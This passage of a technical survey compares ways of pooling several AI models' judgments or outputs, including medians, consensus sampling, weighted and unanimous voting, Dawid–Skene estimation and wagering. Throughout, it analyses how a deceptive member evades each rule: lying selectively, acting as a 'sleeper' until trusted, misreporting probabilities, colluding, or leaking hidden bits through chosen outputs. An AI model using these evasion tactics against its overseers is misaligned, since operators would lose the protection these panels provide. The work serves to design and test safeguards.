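- setting each quality at random to the lowest or highest value, and
- drawing numbers from a distribution that often produces values far outside the scale.

The last kind produced the largest differences. On HelpSteer 2, a dataset with scores from 0 to 4, a corruption rate of 40 percent led to a typical error of about 4,951 points for the average and about 9.2 for the geometric median. The geometric median's error was more than 500 times smaller, but still too large for the result to be useful. The geometric median can't withstand corruption in two or more of the three scores, which happens in about 35 percent of cases at that rate.

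A panel can avoid the problem by rejecting any score outside the scale. A fixed scale also limits how far the paper's main theoretical argument against averaging applies. Acharya and colleagues prove that a single unreliable judge can give the average an "unbounded bias", however many judges there are, but their proof lets that judge's score grow without limit. On a scale from 0 to 4, one judge out of three can move the average by at most 1.33 points. If judges fail at random 30 percent of the time, the average bias is at most 1.2 points.

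The results for scores within the scale are more relevant, and they show a smaller advantage for the geometric median over the average. With 30 percent of scores set to random extremes, one panel's typical error on HelpSteer 2 was 1.18 under the geometric median and about 1.45 under the average. Taking a separate median for each quality also did worse than the geometric median on this kind of corruption. When scores were replaced with zeros or reversed, a larger panel's errors under the geometric median and the average never differed by more than 0.3. With no corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4 percent, and usually by about 1 percent.

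Acharya and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced scores with the reference score plus moderate random noise. All the rules became more accurate as the replacement rate rose, presumably because the noisy scores were better than the judges' own. The average did slightly better than the two medians. A median protects against errors that all point the same way, but averaging is better when errors cancel out.

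The paper also reports that the panel with an error of 1.18 did better than a single judge 18 times its size, which had an error of 1.55. But 30 percent of the single judge's scores were also corrupt, and there were no other judges' scores to offset them. Comparing rules on the same panel is more informative.

Some of these failures happen in practice. In one dataset, the smallest judge produced unreadable output on a third of the items, although the average rate across the judges was 3.4 percent. On HelpSteer 2, the average was 0.6 percent. A panel can handle most such cases by treating an unreadable answer as missing instead of recording a zero.

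A single deceptive judge can corrupt only its own score, whereas the experiment often corrupted two or three at once. But a deceptive judge can choose the cases in which it lies, and the experiment's failures were random.

### The median and the average with three judges

The choice of rule makes a noticeable difference even when nobody is attacking the panel. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), AI models interviewed simulated clients and wrote legal memos. Three other models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the results against a checklist, which covered such things as whether the AI lawyer had asked a necessary question or addressed a legal issue. Each judge's score was the share of items it decided the lawyer had satisfied.

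The benchmark uses the median of the three scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the median with the average on 168,383 sets of three scores. The average difference ranged from 0.035 to 0.066, depending on what the judges were measuring. For the two measures that required the most professional judgment, using the average instead would have changed about half of the scores by more than 0.05.

The median and the average differ most when two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, which makes the median 1 and the average 0.67. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median because it follows the majority, while 0.67 doesn't match any judge's verdict. That is a reasonable argument for yes-or-no questions, but the comparison doesn't show which rule is more accurate. In a separate check, the panel's verdicts agreed with the majority of human legal experts on 95.5 percent of 422 checklist items.

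If one of the three judges lies, the median again protects the panel only when the other two agree. If they give 1 and 0, the liar can set the median to either value, but it can move the average only between 0.33 and 0.67.

*DLawBench* also excludes any judge from the same company as the AI lawyer, which guards against favouritism but leaves only two judges. The panel then averages their scores, and the median of two scores is the same as their average. If one of the two judges lies, it can move the result by as much as 0.5, and there is no third score to show which one is the outlier.

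## Acting only where several models agree

A panel of models can also write code or text instead of judging it. The panel can't average two programs, but it can pool the probabilities that its models give to each one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a program gives the chance that the model would write exactly that program. Unlike a graded belief, this probability doesn't measure whether the model thinks the program is any good.

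The simplest way to combine the models is to pick one at random and use its output. This is linear pooling, because the probability of each output is the average of the probabilities the models give it. Suppose three models each write one of three programs, and only model 3 favours program C, which has a hidden flaw.

| | Program A | Program B | Program C (flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
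| Model 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.427 | 0.267 | 0.307 |

This mixture produces the flawed program, C, 31 percent of the time. Nearly all of that comes from model 3, which has a third of the weight and writes program C 90 percent of the time. In a larger panel, an unsafe member's outputs appear less often, but they still appear in proportion to that member's weight.

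Some dangers provably cannot be found by inspecting a model's output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of steganography, which hides a message in an ordinary-looking image or text. Comparing the probabilities that the panel's models assign to the output can still reveal the message's presence, because the model that hid it was far more likely to produce that exact output than any other model was.

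### The median of the members' probabilities

Kalai and colleagues start with the pointwise median, which takes the median of the members' probabilities for each possible output, then rescales the medians to add up to 1. In the example, the medians are 0.49, 0.30 and 0.01, which add up to 0.80, so rescaling raises the probability of the flawed program from 0.01 to 0.0125.

If most members are safe, the median for any output lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe members give it. The highest is no more than the sum of the safe members' probabilities. The lowest ones, added up over all outputs, give the safe members' overlap, written Δ, which is 1 if the safe members are identical and 0 if they never write the same thing. Dividing by the total of the medians therefore gives

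risk of the median ≤ (sum of the safe members' risks) / Δ,

where a model's risk is its chance of producing an unsafe output. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.80, so the limit is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025.

Kalai and colleagues know of no efficient way to sample from the median distribution. The limit also depends on the overlap between the safe members, which nobody can calculate without knowing which members are safe.

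### Consensus sampling

Their main algorithm avoids both problems by sometimes declining to answer. The operator chooses s, the number of the k members it assumes are safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick a member at random and let it write an output.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k members gives that output.
3. Divide the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k, and return the output with that probability.
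4. Otherwise try again, and after R failed attempts abstain, which means returning nothing.

With s = 2, the three programs fare very differently.

| | Program A | Program B | Program C (flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing it | 0.427 | 0.267 | 0.307 |
| Mean of the two smallest probabilities | 0.295 | 0.150 | 0.010 |
| Chance of accepting it once drawn | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

The algorithm's risk is guaranteed to be at most R times the average risk of the s safest members. The probability of returning a given output in one attempt is the probability of drawing it times the probability of accepting it. The mean of all k probabilities cancels in this product, leaving the mean of the s smallest, which can't exceed the mean over any particular s members, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that one attempt returns something unsafe with a probability no higher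 than those members' average risk, and making up to R attempts multiplies this by at most R.

The proof doesn't require a list of the unsafe outputs or knowledge of which members are safe, and it holds whichever outputs the other members favour. In the example, the average risk of models 1 and 2 is 0.01.

| Maximum attempts R | Returns A or B | Returns C | Abstains | Guaranteed limit on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
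| 1 | 0.445 | 0.010 | 0.545 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.015 | 0.297 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.931 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

Whatever R is, 2.2 percent of the programs the algorithm returns are flawed. Extra attempts only turn abstentions into answers of the same quality, so the guaranteed limit becomes very loose as R grows. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any rule that abstains less often must have a worst-case risk that is a higher multiple of the safe members' risk.

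The guarantee assumes that the algorithm uses each member's true probabilities. Suppose model 3 always writes program C but reports giving it a probability of 0.01. All three reported probabilities are then 0.01, the ratio in step 3 is 1, and the algorithm returns C on the first attempt 34 percent of the time. An operator that runs the models itself can read the probabilities directly, but one that gets the probabilities from an outside company has to trust the company to report them accurately.

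### What the guarantee costs

The biggest drawback is abstention when the safe members have little overlap. If two of three members are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9 to the power R. It takes 22 attempts to bring that limit below 10 percent, and the guaranteed upper limit on risk is then 22 times the safe members' risk.

Harmless differences between models can make their overlap tiny in long outputs. Suppose two models choose repeatedly between two equally good styles of punctuation, and one prefers the first style 60 percent of the time while the other prefers it 40 percent of the time. Their overlap is 0.80 for one choice, 0.49 for eleven independent choices and about 0.04 for 101. Real models tend to stick with a convention once they start using it, which keeps the overlap higher, but Kalai and colleagues still regard low overlap as a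 crucial limitation. They suggest having a small, trusted model write the output from short hints supplied by the larger models. The method suits short answers with a fixed format better than essays.

The panel also loses any good answer that only one member can find, like the flaw in profile B. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a member with unique abilities may also be the saboteur. They mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that seemed the most elegant option when the US standards body NIST adopted it but turned out to contain a backdoor.

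A deceptive member can also force the panel to abstain if s is too small. With s = 1, the algorithm uses only the smallest probability, so a single zero rules out an output, as in logarithmic pooling. If model 3 puts all its probability on program C, the smallest probabilities for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.01. The panel can then return only C, which is flawed, and it does so within ten attempts 9.6 percent of the time. With s = 2, the panel returns C only 2.5 percent of the time under the same sabotage, so assuming fewer safe members isn't always safer. Setting s too high is worse still, because with s = 3 the algorithm accepts everything and becomes the plain mixture.

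Finally, the guarantee covers one request at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe members can influence the result no more than if someone drew R outputs from the safe members and let the unsafe ones choose which to return, if any. Through that choice, they can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information per request. When R is 3, the limit is 2 bits, so leaking a 67-bit secret would take at least 34 answers, which a busy coding panel might produce in an hour.

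An earlier guarantee about copyright has the same weakness. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data so that each protected work is in only one part, then train a separate model on each part. An algorithm that takes the lower of two such models' probabilities, which resembles consensus sampling with s = 1, will rarely reproduce a work missing from one model's training data. But Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can meet their standard and still let a user recover a protected work word for word, a few bits per prompt.

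### Tests on images and medical advice

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images from the model Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three members produced ordinary images, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each of its images. A plain mixture would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling never returned one in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts when R was 1, 23 percent when R was 2, 10 percent when R was 3 and none when R was 4.

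The test checks the arithmetic more than the method's usefulness. Both ordinary members were the same model, so they overlapped completely. In that case the theory predicts abstention rates of about 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent, and the results are consistent with those rates, given how few prompts were used.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Defense via Consensus*. They trained copies of one language model on harmful or harmless medical advice, and also on labeling what a user's request is for. They then built panels of four, with R set to 20. With s = 1, consensus sampling returned a label for about 90 percent of 360 requests but answered only one or two of 80 medical questions, depending on the panel. None of those answers was harmful.

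On the panel with one harmful member, setting s to 3 raised the number of medical answers to 78, one of which was harmful. The harmful member alone gave bad advice on 39 of the 80 questions. The formal guarantee was almost worthless here, because the three harmless members gave bad advice about 4 percent of the time, and the guaranteed limit of 20 times that rate is over 80 percent. The harmless members were also unusually similar because they had trained on the same data, so models from different companies would probably abstain more.

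Narang and colleagues also tried seeking agreement on each token instead of on the whole answer, which let the panel answer every question. One version uses the lowest of the four members' probabilities for each token, and another uses the third highest. With one harmful member, the first version gave 8 harmful answers out of 80 and the second gave 1. With three harmful members, the first gave 13 and the second gave 36, because three members were enough to make the second version choose a harmful token.

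### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable when unsafe members collude. Those members can make the algorithm reject good outputs more often by giving them very low probabilities. The paper proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which works the same way for the first R attempts but records the rejected outputs. If all R attempts fail, it takes the rejected outputs that had the highest chances of acceptance, up to s of them, scores each by summing the k − s largest probabilities the members gave it, and returns the one with the highest score.

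Ignoring the s smallest probabilities prevents a deceptive member from ruling out a good output by giving it a probability of zero. But the number of probabilities left, k − s, is also the number of members that may be unsafe, so those members can determine the whole score. In the example with three programs, each program's score is its highest probability, which is 0.69 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.90 for C. The panel therefore chooses C whenever it is among the outputs considered. With R = 2, the panel returns the flawed program 25 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent under the original algorithm. More attempts reduce the damage because the panel then needs the final step less often.

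The paper's proof adds a term for this final step and treats it as negligible. The term is at most (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that one attempt succeeds. But (1 − Z)^R is also the original algorithm's abstention rate, which averaged 72 percent in the paper's simulations when fewer than half the members were unsafe.

Those simulations measure how often a safe member wrote the final output, so an abstention counts as a failure. Subtracting the abstentions from the failures leaves the cases where an unsafe member wrote the final output. All figures are percentages.

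| | Original: safe member | Original: unsafe member | Original: abstains | Reliable: safe member | Reliable: unsafe member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Half unsafe | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe members collude | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

Reliable Consensus Sampling gives far more usable answers than the original algorithm, but in the first and last rows it also lets through about twice as many outputs from unsafe members. If the panel can pass a request to a human when it abstains, the original algorithm looks better. The criticism about collusion is fair, though, because when unsafe members colluded, they wrote most of the few outputs that the original algorithm returned.

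### Unanimity in voting

The voting rule closest to consensus sampling is unanimity, under which the panel answers only if every member gives the same answer. If each member always gives one fixed answer, consensus sampling with s = 1 is exactly this rule. For larger s, an answer needs more than k − s votes, so at least one safe member chose it. The algorithm then picks among the eligible answers in proportion to the number of votes each has above k − s, as does Guo and Kong's randomised voting rule when there may be k − s liars.

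When a panel answers only if its members all agree, any member can block an answer, but it is hard for a single member to force a wrong answer through. Suppose five members answer a yes-or-no question, each right 70 percent of the time, independently. They all agree in only 17 percent of cases, and are then right 98.6 percent of the time. If one member instead always votes for the wrong answer, the panel answers only when all four honest members are wrong, which happens in 0.8 percent of cases. The panel then almost always abstains, and every answer it gives is wrong, as with s = 1 in the programming example.

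In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how well unanimity works when no model is deceptive, using four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The first two tests below cover mathematics, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy if the panel always answers | All four agree: answered | All four agree: accuracy | At least three agree: answered | At least three agree: accuracy |
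|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6 | 85.0 | 99.5 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 53.4 | 92.5 | 71.8 | 88.8 |
| GPQA | 36.9 | 13.1 | 76.9 | 31.3 | 69.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8 | 48.0 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 55.9 |

Requiring three votes out of four lowers accuracy somewhat, but it stops a single model from blocking an answer that the other three agree on.

Neither unanimity nor consensus sampling can catch a mistake that all the members share. On MMLU-Pro, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3 percent of the questions. Liu examined the six such cases on GPQA and found that two were grading errors and four came from shared habits, such as giving an energy per mole when the official answer was per gram. The same limit applies to attacks. An attacker who plants a backdoor in one model gains little against consensus sampling, but Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks,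 which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models at once.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several models. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, took eight answers from the same small model to each question in a medical exam. The eight answers agreed immediately on 59 percent of the questions, and 13.4 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. They then searched for documents that contradicted each unanimous answer and asked the model again. The model changed 14 to 26.5 percent of its wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of its correct ones, so a changed answer is a useful warning, but most of the wrong answers stayed the same.

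## Weighting members by track record, stated confidence or wagers

Majority voting misses the flaw in profile B because it counts every vote equally. If we knew which members are usually right, we could give their votes more weight.

### The best weights when the panel knows each member's accuracy

Suppose flawed and clean changes are equally common, members err independently, and member i is right with probability pᵢ whether or not there is a flaw. By Bayes' rule, its vote for "flaw" multiplies the odds of a flaw by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and its vote for "no flaw" divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the panel should give the member a weight of

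wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

and choose the side with the larger total. No other way of combining the votes is right more often, because this one always picks the answer that is more probable given all of them. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved this in 1982. If only one change in ten has a flaw, the panel also adds log(1/9), or −2.20, to the total for "flaw". That has the same effect as an extra member that is right 90 percent of the time and has voted "no flaw".

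If the fifth member in profile B has been right 90 percent of the time and the other four 60 percent, the fifth has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each. The four weights total 1.62, so the fifth member outweighs them and the panel blocks the change. Over many changes, the panel would be right 90 percent of the time with these weights, compared with 79 percent under majority voting. But if the members of profile A had the same records, the liar would overrule all four honest members, which majority voting would prevent.

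A member that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight. A member that is right 18 percent of the time has a weight of −1.52, so its vote for an answer counts against that answer as much as a vote against it from a member that is right 82 percent of the time.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to K options, giving a member that is right with probability p a weight of log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, a member that guesses at random is right 25 percent of the time and gets a weight of zero, while one that is right 40 percent of the time gets 0.69.

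### Estimating accuracy with and without known answers

The simplest way to estimate a member's accuracy is to give it questions with known answers. Twenty-five questions are enough to expose a member that lies often. With that many, the estimate for a member that is right 65 percent of the time has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from one that is right 18 percent of the time. But if a member lies only once in a hundred answers, its accuracy might fall from 65 percent to 64, and detecting that difference would take about 9,000 questions.

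When the correct answers aren't known, a panel can use the method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It starts by treating the majority's answers as provisionally correct and estimates each member's accuracy from them. It then weights the votes by accuracy to get new provisional answers, re-estimates the accuracies from those, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

This can work because accurate members agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. If two members err independently on yes-or-no questions, they agree with probability

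a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which is the same as 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). With three members there are three such equations, and solving them gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose members 1 and 2 agree 66 percent of the time, members 1 and 3 agree 58 percent, and members 2 and 3 agree 54 percent. Then (2p₁ − 1)² is 0.64, so member 1 is right either 90 percent of the time or 10 percent. In the first case, members 2 and 3 are right 70 and 60 percent of the time, and in the second, 30 and 40 percent. Both cases fit the votes equally well, so collecting more votes would not show which is true.

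To choose between the solutions, the method has to assume that most members are better than chance. Two liars on a panel of three can exploit this. If they know the truth and always vote against it, and the honest member is right 70 percent of the time, the liars agree with each other in every case and with the honest member in 30 percent of cases. Two perfect members and one that is right 30 percent of the time would produce the same pattern, so the method treats the liars as perfect.

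Honest members can mislead it too. It assumes independent errors, so two models with the same blind spots look more reliable than they are.

### Councils of three models

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* tested these ideas on a council of three fairly small models: Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and GPT-4.1 nano. They judged 1,500 claims true or false, and the experiment ran three times. On each claim, every member proposed an answer and then had two rounds in which it could propose again, challenge another member or concede.

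In the attacks, one or two members received the correct answer in their prompt, with instructions to argue for the most defensible wrong answer while behaving like ordinary members. The same members were adversaries throughout, including on the questions used to estimate reliability.

The paper's own rules use only which answers members support or oppose, not what they write. One version estimates a single reliability for each member. The other estimates how often each member supports each answer, given which answer is correct. Both start from 25 questions with known answers, as do the logistic regression and the vote restricted to members that beat chance. Mixture-of-Agents has a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, read the members' written answers and combine them into one. The table gives the share of claims each method judged correctly.

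| Method | No adversary | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.734 | 0.573 | 0.369 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 0.718 | 0.561 | 0.483 |
| Dawid–Skene, no known answers | 0.659 | 0.664 | 0.178 |
| Vote among members that beat chance | 0.726 | 0.751 | 0.661 |
| Logistic regression | 0.751 | 0.814 | 0.865 |
| One reliability per member | 0.751 | 0.794 | 0.734 |
| Error pattern per member | 0.758 | 0.812 | 0.892 |

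With one adversary on the panel, the paper's rules did better than a majority vote does when every member is honest. A member that can identify the right answer and reliably votes against it is very informative once its votes are counted in reverse. Logistic regression, a standard method that fits weights to the same counts, did equally well, so the known answers seem to matter more than the formula. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the regression was clearly better, scoring 81 percent against 75 for the best of the paper's rules. On medical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe, the regression scored 72 percent and the best rule 74.

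Mixture-of-Agents did no better than a majority vote against one adversary, presumably because the model that combines the answers reads the adversary's arguments. With two adversaries, Dawid–Skene converged on their answers, as the equations predict, and was right less than 18 percent of the time. The mirror-image solution, which reverses every answer, would have been right about 82 percent of the time. Even with no adversary, Dawid–Skene copied one member on every claim, a known weakness of the method on very small panels.

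The weighted rules did best when the adversary gave the wrong answer most often. In a simulation, a single adversary switched some or all of its moves to the wrong answer. The rule that gives each member a single reliability was right 92 percent of the time when the adversary switched every move, but only 71 percent when it switched a fifth of them, barely better than a majority vote at 70.5 percent. An adversary that understands the rule would therefore give the wrong answer only some of the time.

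The more detailed rule also depends on the adversary continuing to make the same kind of errors. On the medical questions with two adversaries, it was right 84 percent of the time when they chose their wrong answers the same way during and after estimation. When they changed their method, its accuracy fell to between 53 and 58 percent on the paper's multiple-choice tests. The simpler rule was less accurate at its best but was less affected by such changes, because it depends only on how often a member is right.

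### A member that waits

Weighting members by track record protects a panel only against those that misbehave while the record is being built. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* uses the term "sleeper" for a member that is honest while its reliability is being estimated and hostile afterwards. When two of the three members were sleepers, the rule with one reliability per member was right 17 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a majority vote, so the weights made the attack worse.

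A single sleeper can do the same on a larger panel. Suppose four honest members are each right 70 percent of the time, independently, and the sleeper has earned a record of 90 percent. Its weight is 2.20 and theirs are 0.85 each, so it can decide the outcome unless all four vote against it.

| | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth member honest, right 90% of the time | 0.890 | 0.917 |
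| Fifth member knows the truth and always votes against it | 0.652 | 0.240 |

The weights raise accuracy by less than 3 percentage points while the fifth member is honest and lower it by 41 points when it starts lying. Both effects come from the same cases, those in which the panel trusts one member over most of the others. A panel could cap the weights, but any cap that lets a three-to-one majority of the other members overrule the fifth turns this rule back into a majority vote.

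Re-estimating the weights regularly limits the damage. In the paper's experiment, accuracy recovered from 17 to 45 percent once the sleepers had been hostile for a fifth of the latest estimation period, and to 56 percent at three tenths. Comparing each member's new error pattern with its old one also gave a warning at one fifth, when the change was more than twice what chance would produce, but at one tenth chance could have explained it. A member that lies on only one important case would not show such a change, and the lie would be discovered too late to affect the decision.

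Weighting by track record also requires each model to behave consistently across questions. If an attacker can take over a different model on each question, every model's record gets a little worse and none stands out.

### Scores that change with every answer

Some systems update each member's weight continuously. In the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, every member starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5. After each question, a judge model gives the team's answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each member's contribution C to it. With a learning rate η, the new score is

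old score × (1 + η × C × r).

If η is 0.1 and a member contributes 0.5 each time, twenty bad answers lower its score from 0.50 to 0.18, and twenty good ones then raise it to 0.48. A patient liar can therefore regain most of the credibility it loses. Scores also never fall below zero, so the system can ignore a persistent liar but cannot treat its answers as evidence for the opposite, as it could with negative weights.

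The tests used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters in teams of five, three of them adversarial. On school arithmetic problems, giving the scores to the model that combined the answers raised one team's accuracy from 65 to 75.5 percent. Majority voting did even better on those problems, partly because the adversaries sometimes gave up their wrong answers during discussion. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. The system with scores stayed near 31 percent with one to four adversaries, while the same system without scores never exceeded 24 percent.

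The method shifts the problem of trust from the members to the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge with a 3-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of their best arithmetic team fell by 54 percent. They acknowledge that if the judge has to be much stronger than the members, it may be better to give it the questions directly.

*Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate record of each member's performance in each subject, which makes sense if one member is good at geology and another at mathematics. Models grade past answers, and another model reads the new answers together with the grades and writes a merged one. The merged answers scored higher than every individual model in eight of nine subjects, but lower than most of them in biology. All the members were honest. A model that merges written answers is exposed to a liar's arguments,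 as in Mixture-of-Agents.

### Using members' predictions of one another

A panel can also ask members how they expect the others to vote. In 2017, Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that gets more votes than members predicted. Suppose a library normally cleans its input but one version does not. Reviewers that know this vote "flaw" and expect most others to miss it, while the rest expect nearly everyone to vote "no flaw". If members predict on average that 25 percent will vote "flaw" and 40 percent do, "flaw" is surprisingly popular and wins despite being the minority answer. This method could help a panel like the one in profile B reach the right answer.

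Ai and colleagues adapt the surprisingly popular rule to AI models without asking the models to predict each other's answers. Instead, they calculate from past answers how often one model gives an answer when another does. They prove that, under assumptions that include independent errors and members at least as good as chance, the rule gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. An inverted version gives it a larger lead than majority voting. This version subtracts the support an answer would be expected to get if each member had voted differently, which favours answers whose supporters usually agree with one another.

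In their example, two members are always right and the other two toss coins. When both coin-tossers choose the wrong answer, majority voting produces a tie, but the inverted rule is never wrong because it follows the pair that always agrees.

If two colluding liars took the place of that pair and always gave the same wrong answer, the pattern of votes would be identical and the rule would always follow them. The method excludes this case only by assuming that everyone is at least as good as chance, so it has the same weakness as Dawid–Skene.

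Among honest models, the benefit was small. With four models including GPT-4o and Phi-4, the best method estimated each model's accuracy from past agreement and then applied the optimal weights. It raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.7 percent on predicting which of two answers people prefer. On MMLU, it raised accuracy from 89.3 to 90.4 percent, still below the best single model's 91.0 percent. On the MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17 to 25 percent.

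### Why stated confidence is a poor weight

A member's stated confidence needs no history and can vary from question to question, but it lets a liar choose its own weight. If the panel applies the optimal formula to stated confidence instead of past accuracy, it is multiplying the members' odds. The liar in profile A, which claims to be 99 percent sure that there is no flaw, gets a weight of 4.60, while the four honest members have a combined weight of 1.63.

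Honest models' confidence is often unreliable too. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in pairs and privately estimate their chances of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100 percent. The average estimate was 73 percent at the start and rose to 83 percent after the models read their opponents' arguments. In 62 percent of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75 percent or more. When models debated copies of themselves and the prompt said their chance was exactly 50 percent, the average estimate still rose from 50 to 57 percent. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better.

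In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, when no member was an adversary, members stated about 83 percent confidence and were right 73 percent of the time. Weighting their votes by confidence gave the same accuracy as weighting them equally.

A model may also be highly confident only because it has read a persuasive argument. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a model explain the true answer to a question in neutral terms, a second argue forcefully for a false one, and a third choose between them. The third often chose the false answer with confidence. All five models tested were small.

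Sometimes the best-informed member should be the least confident. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, built a forecasting test in which the background facts suggest a nearly certain answer, but further evidence often moves the correct probability towards the middle. They gave this further evidence to only one of four copies of the same model. A rule that gives more weight to more certain forecasts assigned that copy the lowest weight every time.

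A panel can correct honest overconfidence by comparing past confidence with past accuracy. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) applies this correction to pairs of models before adding their log-odds. The sum is still too extreme because the two models partly repeat the same evidence, so the paper multiplies the sum by a discount between 0 and 1. If two models agree on an answer with corrected confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, the plain sum gives 0.90 and a discount of 0.6 gives 0.79. The discount lowers the panel's confidence without changing which answer it picks.

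This kind of correction can't deal with a member that exaggerates selectively. If the member's reports of 0.99 have been right 85 percent of the time, the panel will treat its next 0.99 as 0.85, even if that report is a lie.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

The panel's operator can reward members for accuracy instead of correcting their reports. The reward should follow a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which only an honest report earns the best expected score. Rewards make most sense when the members are services run by different companies, or when the rewards are used to train a model.

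With wagers, each member puts a stake on its report, and the panel averages the members' probabilities using the stakes as weights. In an older design that Luo and colleagues describe, a member's profit is its stake multiplied by the difference between its score and the stake-weighted average of everyone's scores, so money only moves between members. But a member does best to stake either nothing or the maximum allowed, so the panel learns little from the stake about how much better informed that member is. Honesty is also no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy if members revise their beliefs after seeing the others' reports.

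Luo and colleagues change two things. They compare a member's score only with the other members' scores, so its own report and stake can't affect the comparison, and they charge a fee that grows with the square of the stake. If a member stakes w and expects to beat the others by A points, its expected profit is

wA − cw²,

where c sets the size of the fee. This is largest when w = A/(2c). If A is negative, the best stake is zero. An honest report maximises A whatever the other members do, so a member that cares only about profit should report honestly.

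In profile B, the fifth member estimates its own Brier score at 0.02. If it can predict what the others report, it estimates theirs at about 0.31. With c = 0.5, it should stake 0.29. If each of the cautious members stakes 0.05, the panel's probability of a flaw rises from 0.55 under plain averaging to 0.76.

The operator may have to pay out more than it takes in, although for scores between 0 and 1 the loss on a question is at most 1/(4c). A member that can see the others' reports may also be able to make a guaranteed profit, and so gain influence without knowing anything, by reporting something in between. This works because an averaged forecast scores better than the individual forecasts do on average. A second version prevents this by comparing each member's score with that of the others' pooled forecast.

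A small network attached to each model learned from past payouts how much to stake. In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered research questions, but only one copy, a different one each time, saw the relevant abstract. Plain averaging was right 67 percent of the time, while weighting by wagers was right 87 percent of the time, about as often as the copy with the abstract. With four different models and no extra information, the gains over plain averaging were smaller, from 76.5 to 81.2 percent on medical exam questions and from 85.2 to 86.8 percent on MMLU. These tests show that wagers can help identify the informed member. They don't show whether wagers deter a liar, because the models gave their ordinary predictions and only the stakes were learned.

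### When payment fails

A scoring rule can be applied only when the outcome is known, and often it never is. A flaw in released code, for example, may stay hidden for years. If the operator scores members against the panel's own verdict, it rewards them for predicting that verdict. The fifth member of profile B would then score best by reporting a low probability, because it predicts that the others will vote "no flaw".

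Payment also fails if a member cares more about the decision than about the money. Suppose the honest members in profile A each stake 0.05. Their reports average 0.60, so the liar can get the change approved by reporting 0.20 and staking slightly more than 0.067. With c = 0.5, its expected loss is about 0.013 units, or $13 if a unit is worth $1,000. The operator can raise the stakes, but it rarely knows how much a saboteur would pay, and no stake deters a model that is indifferent to the payments.

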